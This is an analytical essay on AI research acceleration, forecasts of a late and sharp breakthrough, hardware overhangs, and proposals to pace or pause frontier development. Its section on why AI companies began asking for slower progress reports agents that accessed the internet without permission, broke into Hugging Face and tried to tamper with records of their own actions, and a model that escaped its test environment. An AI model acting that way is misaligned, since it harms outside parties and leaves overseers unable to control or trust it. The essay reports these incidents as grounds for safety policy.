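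Code is only one part of research, and AI makes it easy enough to write that people use it for minor purposes. In the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The two comparisons have different baselines, but if code measured research speed, Anthropic's research would have become several times as fast between the spring and the summer. The capability scores show no sign of such a speedup. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from the 8-fold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

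Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company also tracks whether people or AI lead its research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. By August, AI led about 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work involved real collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

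The 26% is Claude's rating of work done by Claude, and it doesn't measure how long the work takes. If it were a share of working time, and that work became instantaneous while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because tasks that AI leads still take time and someone has to check the results.

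OpenAI has reported similar changes. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving their agents harder tasks. The company thought agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but that overall progress would probably increase less than these measures of activity because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

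Spending on agents has grown even faster. Emberson measured how much OpenAI's researchers used them, valued at the prices outside customers pay, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. dprkay read from OpenAI's graph that the heaviest tenth of users were each using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August. Agent use is an input to research, so its value depends on what the agents produce. It also can't keep doubling every month for long unless the cost of running agents falls very quickly.

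### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind also uses AI to write most of its production code, but in October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

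At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, took a position closer to Anthropic's. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements may be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI could supply that extra effort without making the capability index rise faster. AI's contribution might also have grown since October. But the October finding is better evidence about the pace of progress, because it came from a measurement and the November remark came from an interview.

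Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had plenty of AI-written code, but only Anthropic's scores clearly sped up, so it is hard to treat such code as a sign of acceleration. Google DeepMind's result does not refute METR's assessment, because Anthropic may have better research agents or use them more effectively. The two companies also use separate indexes, and outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from that.

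### Which limits are falling faster?

If METR is right that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, software is improving faster there, whether or not AI is the cause. Davidson pointed out that anyone who doubts AI's role must explain the faster progress another way, for instance by accepting that research effort now brings larger gains than people had thought. Under either explanation, some software limits are falling sooner than the trend before late 2025 implied. The faster progress does not show that full automation would set off an explosion, which depends on *r* staying above 1 with a fixed amount of hardware.

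The good evidence of AI's limits is mainly on well-specified tasks. Benchmarks usually have answers that a computer can check, and Anthropic's models now get nearly full marks on many of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures how long a task AI can complete, has a similar problem. It uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and its results are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. The best models are therefore harder to measure now that the question of acceleration has become important.

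Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, have also risen very fast. But the index began only in October 2025, so there is no earlier pace to compare with, and models may have been improving just as quickly at this kind of work before then.

There is no trend to measure in AI's ability to learn from experience or judge which research is worth doing. Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on people for these abilities when they choose research directions. AI can already help people test ideas for improving them, and faster testing should bring a solution sooner if researchers mostly need to try many variations of known methods. But if the solution depends on an idea that nobody has thought of testing, even a tenfold increase in research labour might make little difference until someone thinks of it.

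## How probable is a late and sudden breakthrough now?

A breakthrough that is both late and sudden now looks unlikely, but far from impossible. Under one set of illustrative assumptions, the chance is about 7%, and changing one assumption at a time gives values between 2% and 17%. The chance is low mainly because human-level AI may well arrive without a long delay.

The probability has two parts:

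P(late and sharp) = P(late) × P(sharp, if late).

"Late" needs a date. By Carlsmith's central estimate, chips for a brain-sized system have been affordable since 2020, so even a breakthrough in 2027 would be late in a narrow sense. But Shulman and Sandberg described a long wait in which hardware is plentiful and the key idea is still missing. A fairer test is whether human-level AI is still missing well after growth in compute has slowed from its present rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which that growth slows from about 2028, so the end of 2035 is a reasonable date to use.

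### What happens when compute grows more slowly?

Spending on AI chips can't keep growing at its recent rate for another decade, and power supplies also set a limit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching that limit. Over a decade, that is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with 4.5-fold in the years before the paper.

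Slower growth in compute would also slow the search for better software. Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, tried to calculate by how much. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. In their model, experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, so when compute grows steadily, so do algorithms. The result is

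growth of time horizon = *h* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute.

Here *h* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and *r* is the returns to research effort, counting only compute for experiments as effort. They estimated *h* at about 0.45 from two families of open models, and cited an estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon doubles about every seven months if compute doubles twice a year, which is close to what METR observed from 2019 to 2025. If compute doubles only once a year, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months.

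Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implied. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the work toward them happens after progress slows.

The dates are already doubtful. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The measure is also in dispute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with new statistical models. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

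A more important limitation is that Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software intelligence explosion from the start. If extra AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, the slowdown matters much less. Their forecast therefore describes the cases in which a late breakthrough is still possible but gives no reason to expect one.

In those cases the hazard rate falls too. Suppose each doubling of compute gives researchers a 10% chance of finding the missing method. With two doublings a year, the hazard rate is 19% a year. If spending then levels off and compute grows only because chips deliver 30% more compute per dollar each year, the hazard rate drops to about 4%. A search that has not succeeded by then could easily go on for decades.

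### How soon do forecasters expect human-level AI?

Several prominent forecasts shifted to earlier dates in November 2026. Patel had once suggested a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

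Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. Models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 were solving famous open problems three years later, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same kind of persistence. But the change of mind was not based on a new way of learning. In June, Patel (2026) doubted in *The sample efficiency black hole* that models had become much better at learning from limited data, and in late November Patel still thought that weak learning abilities made them less useful at work. The forecast assumes that AI researchers will remove this limit or that AI can succeed despite it.

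The AI Futures Project went further. In August its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 10 November all the group's forecasters thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

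The group estimated these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up reported by research staff gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when it kept only the simulations that matched METR's findings at Anthropic.

METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and even with Kokotajlo's settings their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. A miss this large is a reason to trust the model's next forecast less. The group had also been too optimistic before, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised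 to 75%.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, much earlier than the title of a previous interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu suggests, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

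The large surveys of AI researchers are too old to reflect any of this. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were already much more optimistic. In February 2025, their median date for the first general AI system was mid-2030, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse.

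These forecasts can't simply be averaged, partly because they predict different things. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, which includes physical work, so it is compatible with AI that does computer work at a human level by 2035. Patel's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts also share evidence, because both rely on METR's assessment. If Anthropic's redactions hide a mistake in it, both forecasts are too early.

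### Byrnes's argument for a sudden breakthrough

The best-developed recent case for a sharp breakthrough comes from Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*. It does not require AI to improve itself, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating what people have written. They will never be able to do some important things, such as founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.
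2. People can do those things, so some learning method makes them possible. Byrnes thinks the method is mainly that of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, so the core of the method should be fairly simple.
3. Somebody will eventually work it out. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that this would take 5 to 25 years.
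4. The new method will need very little compute, perhaps one gaming graphics card to train a human-level system from scratch.
5. A system that learns for itself has to climb to human level without copying, and whatever takes it that far will take it further. Once it does anything impressive that language models can't, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence.

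Byrnes expects the last step to take zero to two years. The faster half of that range would count as sharp, meaning that the step takes weeks or months. He also expects little warning, because until then the method would look like another obscure research topic.

Recent progress in language models does not directly refute this. In a June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes regretted using the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess engines, which get better every year but will never take over the world. He can therefore accept almost any new benchmark score, which makes the first step hard to test. But the list of things that language models supposedly cannot do has been shrinking fast, and the step becomes less believable each time they gain one of those abilities.

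### How much more efficiently could a machine learn?

Of Byrnes's steps, the fourth would create a huge overhang. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave it some support by roughly estimating that language models need 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn. They used Ajeya Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning, and assumed that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ to train and would be about as capable as a person.

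GPT-6 Astra in fact took only about 10²⁷ operations. With that figure, the same method gives a gap of about 1,000-fold, and closing it would still be an enormous saving. This estimate assumes that Astra matches a person, but it doesn't at learning on the job. If the first human-level system needs more computation than Astra did, the gap will be larger.

Like Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought software could go well beyond the brain. Unlike an artificial network, the brain cannot use one learned connection in many places at once. It also sees about 10,000 times too little data in a lifetime for its size, by the rules developers use to balance a network's size against its training data.

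Some comparisons make people look more efficient at learning than they are. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, while a self-driving car needs vast amounts of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the teenager has already had about two decades of other training. This answers the driving example well, but it does not change the figure of 10²⁴, which already counts the whole of childhood.

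Byrnes expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations if GPT-4 is the comparison. Ten H100 chips could perform that many in about 12 days at peak speed. That total is only a fiftieth of the estimate for a human lifetime, so either the brain does much less useful computation than Cotra supposed or the new method has to be more efficient than the brain from the start. The human brain shows that learning is possible with far less compute than today's methods use, but it doesn't give comparable support for the further factor of 50.

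### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* with a version of Christiano's argument from precursors. He argued that somebody will have a worse method before anyone has the complete one, and that it may already be useful combined with language models. He thinks this early version might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, so people would first run it on a huge cluster. Such a system would be doing large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt expects the change to take from six months to a few years, and possibly a decade.

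The two positions differ on who could build such a machine and how quickly it could then be improved. A thousand times a human lifetime's computation is 10²⁷ operations, about as much as it took to train GPT-6 Astra. If that much is needed, only a few companies could afford it, everyone would know about the result, and further progress would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. If ten chips are enough from the start, tens of thousands of groups could try it, and a large company could repeat a small group's success on a vastly greater scale the same week.

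Greenblatt's example from the game of Go is consistent with both a gradual and a sudden breakthrough. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing, needed perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. Increasing compute 300-fold would take many years for a system that already fills the largest data centre, but a system that runs on ten chips would need only 3,000, which any big AI company already has.

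Byrnes doubts that a partial version would be useful. Language models already use the parts of the brain's method that researchers understand, and he thinks adding imitation to the missing part would hinder it. One commenter replied that evolution improves brains in small steps and keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's method should consist of many parts that are each useful. Another replied that the steam engine also developed step by step, yet somebody copying one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Both could be right, because researchers may not find the parts in the order evolution did.

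Some training methods might look unsuccessful until late, even to the people using them. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes training very large networks in a deliberately unstable way, so that they perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise well. This is only a proposal, but if something like it worked, the breakthrough would come without a series of steadily better models as a warning.

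### Would the big laboratories find it first?

A late breakthrough also requires that the world's best-funded research groups keep missing the idea. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that they probably wouldn't miss it for long. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives the same results as Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

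The rule gives a 50% chance that nobody will have made an advance as big as the transformer by the end of 2035, and a 64% chance that nobody will have made one as big as deep learning. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies because the number of researchers is growing fast. He also expects little delay after the advance, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger models, and the computers for that now exist.

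The companies may not be searching as hard as they could. Alexander thinks they won't risk much on new approaches while larger language models keep getting better. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about this, and one pointed to Sutskever's company as evidence that the search has already begun. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no reason to expect the answer within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found it. Another noted that large training runs have only recently become cheap, which makes the older failures weak evidence.

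AI might also do the searching. Byrnes expects language models to remain tools for researchers, like search engines. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis considered the opposite, that models able to do original mathematics could invent the method that replaces them. In 2025 Byrnes pointed out that a mathematical problem can resist great effort for a long time and still have an elegant answer. AI has since solved several problems that had resisted people for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem. These results are consistent with his point, but they make it less likely that a missing learning method will stay hidden for decades, at least if researchers can test candidates with few resources.

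### How often does technology jump?

Sudden jumps happen, but rarely. AI Impacts searched the history of technology and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. The most extreme was the first nuclear weapons, which brought about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram but no clear jump in energy per dollar. AI Impacts looked at many of the ten cases because somebody suspected a jump, so they do not give a reliable frequency.

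Byrnes concedes that it is "rather rare" for a very profitable technology to make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier. His examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but thousands of engineers were not competing to invent them. The chain reaction is a closer parallel because it depended on physics that nobody had understood a few years earlier, but for the same reason it could hardly have come much sooner.

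These base rates are evidence against a sharp arrival, but they are not conclusive. A jump in learning efficiency would be unusual compared with how other technologies have improved. But because so much hardware is already in place, even a fairly modest jump could have a much larger effect than a similar one in bridges or ships.

### An early sharp singularity would rule out the late one

Many of the people who now fear a sudden change expect it soon. Christiano predicted a gradual transition in a 2018 essay. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). In Kokotajlo's similar scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027 or soon after, on hardware that companies are already using, and progress then accelerates.

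That would be a sharp change, but not a late one. It requires only a feedback loop that speeds up quickly enough, not a decade of unused computers or a single missing idea. If it happens, human-level AI will already exist by 2035, so the late breakthrough can't occur. Evidence that the loop has started, such as METR's, therefore makes a sudden change more likely overall but a late one less likely. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 20%, which leaves 80% for all other outcomes. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, which leaves less than half. In both cases, the remainder includes gradual progress as well as a late breakthrough.

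### An illustrative estimate

Human-level AI will be late only if today's methods fall short until the end of 2035, even with AI doing much of the research, and nobody finds a better method by then. Suppose the first condition has a 40% chance, which is between what Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts suggest, and the second has a 60% chance, which is within the range that Lindy's law gives. The chance of a late arrival is then 24%. If a late arrival has a 30% chance of being sharp, because useful precursors would usually spread the change over a year or more, the chance of a late and sharp arrival is about 7%.

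None of these inputs is a measurement. The table changes one at a time:

| Assumption | Today's methods fall short | No better method by 2035 | Sharp, if late | Late and sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40% | 60% | 30% | 7% |
| Today's methods are very likely to be enough | 10% | 60% | 30% | 2% |
| Today's methods are very unlikely to be enough | 90% | 60% | 30% | 16% |
| The search goes quickly | 40% | 40% | 30% | 5% |
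| The search goes slowly | 40% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Precursors nearly always come first | 40% | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Byrnes is probably right about compute | 40% | 60% | 70% | 17% |

The speed of the search matters least. The other two inputs look about equally important, but they are connected. If today's methods fall short because they lack one efficient and powerful way of learning, a late arrival is also more likely to be sharp. Setting the first input to 90% and sharpness to 70% gives 38%. Whether today's methods are enough therefore matters most, and it is also the input that developments over the next few years will test most directly.

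Suppose that human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2030. If today's methods were going to be enough, there is, say, an 80% chance that they would have succeeded by then. A new method would have had perhaps a 25% chance of turning up. With the first row of the table as the starting point, the chance that today's methods will fall short would rise from 40% to 71%, and the chance of a late arrival from 24% to 57%. The chance of a late and sharp breakthrough would be about 17%, more than twice what it is now.

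## Would it be safer to remove the limits sooner?

Removing the limits sooner would probably not make AI safer now. The argument for doing so was stronger in 2010, when most of the spare hardware did not yet exist. As of late 2026, that hardware exists, an early breakthrough could also be sudden, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for slower progress.

### The case for haste

Sandberg's suggestion in *Why early singularities are softer* depends on this reasoning:

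1. The later the breakthrough comes, the sharper it will be.
2. Sharp transitions are more dangerous than gradual ones.
3. People can therefore reduce the danger by removing the software limits sooner.

The second premise has wide support. In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) to sudden jumps in ability. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers have time to find its faults and can use older, well-tested systems to help check it. Chan and colleagues add that some defences can't speed up as much as the threats. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

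Even a gradual change can go badly if nobody acts on the warnings, and having good safeguards already in place makes a sudden one less dangerous.

The first premise fails if an early breakthrough would be just as sharp. Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers suggests it could be. It also matters which limit people remove. An AI that could judge which research is worth doing would have one of the main abilities that automated AI research still lacks, so hurrying to build one might cause the kind of change Sandberg hoped to avoid.

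Even if both premises are true, removing the limits sooner leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a late, sharp breakthrough has the illustrative 7% chance of happening, and is 20 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than whatever would happen instead. Preventing it entirely would lower the overall risk by 1.4 points. But in the same example, there is a 76% chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2035 anyway. If hurried preparation raised the risk in those cases by about 1.8 points, it would cancel the whole benefit.

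The balance changes for someone who is nearly sure that today's methods will fall short and that their replacement will arrive suddenly. If they put the chance of a late, sharp breakthrough at 38%, ruling it out would lower the risk by 7.6 percentage points. Hurried preparation would have to add about 16 points to the risk in the early cases to cancel that. But this person must also believe that extra effort would find the missing method much sooner, which Sandberg doubted.

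### Does a pause create an overhang?

A pause in AI development could cause a late breakthrough by holding back software while chips improve. In February 2023, OpenAI made a similar argument for starting early, saying that less spare computing power would have built up and the transition would probably be slower.

Graphics chips had doubled in performance per dollar every 2.5 years. At that rate, Belrose calculated, they would offer 16 times the performance per dollar after a ten-year pause and 256 times after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much more powerful models. Belrose thought that lifting it in stages would help but not solve the problem, and that a pause would become harder to enforce as chips got cheaper.

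A short pause creates a much smaller overhang. At Belrose's rate, chips become only about 1.7 times better value in two years. The overhang is bigger if companies keep buying chips as fast as before, since the total would grow 2.5-fold a year, or about sixfold in two years. It is bigger still if the pause covers only the largest training runs and researchers keep improving their methods on small models. However, nobody could test those methods at full scale during the pause, so some might not work there.

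One reply from supporters of a pause is that governments could limit hardware as well. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, want it to cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Belrose expected limits on chips to be politically harder because so many other products use chips. That is less of an obstacle for the specialised chips in AI data centres than for those in games consoles.

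Another reply is that a pause would slow investment in chips. Companies that could not train larger models would need fewer chips, so chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop the next generation. This is partly right, but demand for running existing models already exceeded supply in 2026, so companies would probably still buy many chips.

PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarises an analysis that looked for similar overhangs in other technologies and found no clear examples. This is only weak evidence that a pause in AI would be harmless, because people have rarely halted a technology while its most important component kept improving.

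The most important disagreement is over how safety researchers would use the extra time. Belrose thought they would waste much of it, because they learn by testing their ideas on capable models and a pause would leave them with GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general-purpose AI to study, and Belrose thought their theoretical work achieved very little.

### Why AI companies began to ask for slower progress

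Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with much of this about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their risks was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal about what can go wrong from the models of 2026. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety.

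Amodei changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because of an incident earlier in the year. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests, according to Chan and colleagues. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data) and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They caused little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet.

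Amodei does not want to halt training. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed to the first step. In November, Amodei (2026) followed the plan with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

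OpenAI and Anthropic have both already slowed down a little. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September and that this had hurt it competitively. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next generation of models by six weeks, though not because of an accident. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow by about 11% in six weeks, so a delay that long creates hardly any overhang.

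The same report describes a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The industry would raise the cap as it became more confident about safety. Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the cap.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies decide. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone down. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits and outsiders to check them, but it doesn't show that slower progress would be a mistake.

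### What should the limit be on?

A limit on training compute would be easy to state, but by Kaplan's account it would miss much of the recent progress, which came from better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead proposed "common limits" on the models' ability, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular safety milestone, such as a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

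*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, a model would reach the range about five to six months after GPT-6.2 Astra, in the spring of 2027. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, this would take about three to four years. If the recent trend is real and continues, the companies have very little time to agree on a first limit.

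Loss is also a flawed basis for limits. A model that divides text into more tokens has less to predict in each one, so Anthropic's models, which use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, would seem closer to a fixed limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises further problems raised by Kaplan, who shares the aim of avoiding self-improvement without human oversight. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, although models trained that way are hard to align. Developers could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

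That last problem is a software overhang rather than a hardware one. If researchers kept improving their methods while a limit held back pretraining, lifting the limit could bring several improvements into use at once. To prevent this, a limit has to cover some of the research as well as the finished models.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a way to do this. Companies would log what they use their chips for, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an outside auditor check them. In an invented example, a company that uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable cuts that share to 20%, and then uses more than half of its compute to serve customers. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

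The chips would stay busy under this plan, but a company could switch them back to capabilities research. If the limit ended suddenly, compute for that research would jump 3.3-fold. A fixed share would also lose its effect over time. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after about 16 months. To keep the limit effective, the permitted share would have to keep shrinking, or the company would have to buy fewer chips.

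The rules must also separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities research, because mislabelling some harmless work does less damage than leaving a loophole. It would still exempt narrowly defined safety work, so that companies could use the freed chips for that work.

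### A ten-year delay by treaty

Voluntary limits work only if every leading developer accepts them, and a company that slows down alone may just fall behind. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how hard it would be for OpenAI to get the others to agree. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) already discussed the objection that regulation would fail because countries compete.

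The AI Futures Project recommends a treaty to delay superintelligence. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group recommends but does not predict, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The strongest reason for a treaty is that each country could be careful without falling behind the other.

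The analysis *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the plan as a treaty on compute. This matters for the overhang because chips would keep providing more computing power per dollar throughout the ten years. A treaty that controls both the stock of chips and their use can stop developers from putting all the improvement into AI at once. But governments would have to keep the controls in place for the whole decade and then relax them slowly.

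A treaty would be least effective against the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects. Inspectors can find a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't find every group that owns ten chips. If a small group could train human-level AI, a ten-year delay for the large companies would give the small group ten more years to find the method first. So the treaty is a better plan if today's methods are enough to reach human-level AI than if they are not.

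The politics may be harder than the inspections. In a comment on the group's announcement, one reader said the scenario seems to assume that political leaders will share the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also thought that a government that worried about AI would be tempted to take over the companies.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be best for people who are alive today. His strongest reason against a long delay is that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

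(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That compares an immediate launch with no launch at all. Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. In a simplified version of the model, about one person in 40 dies in each year of delay. If the risk at launch is 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points. Amodei claims that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A reduction that large would easily be enough, so someone could accept Bostrom's reasoning and still support a short delay.

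Bostrom thinks the best time for the delay is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. He expects very fast safety progress for the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

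The first half of this advice resembles Sandberg's, but the second half works only if someone is able to stop. After a sharp breakthrough, a developer might learn that several rivals were only weeks behind, and it could then lose its lead if it spent a year on careful testing. The companies or governments would need to agree on a pause in advance. That is easier while only a few companies can afford the hardware, which is a reason to prefer an early breakthrough even if it is no more gradual than a late one.

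Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose interests count. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk of human extinction. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so anyone who gives them much weight should accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticised the paper in *Full speed ahead*, where he called arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

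### Would brain emulation be a safer route?

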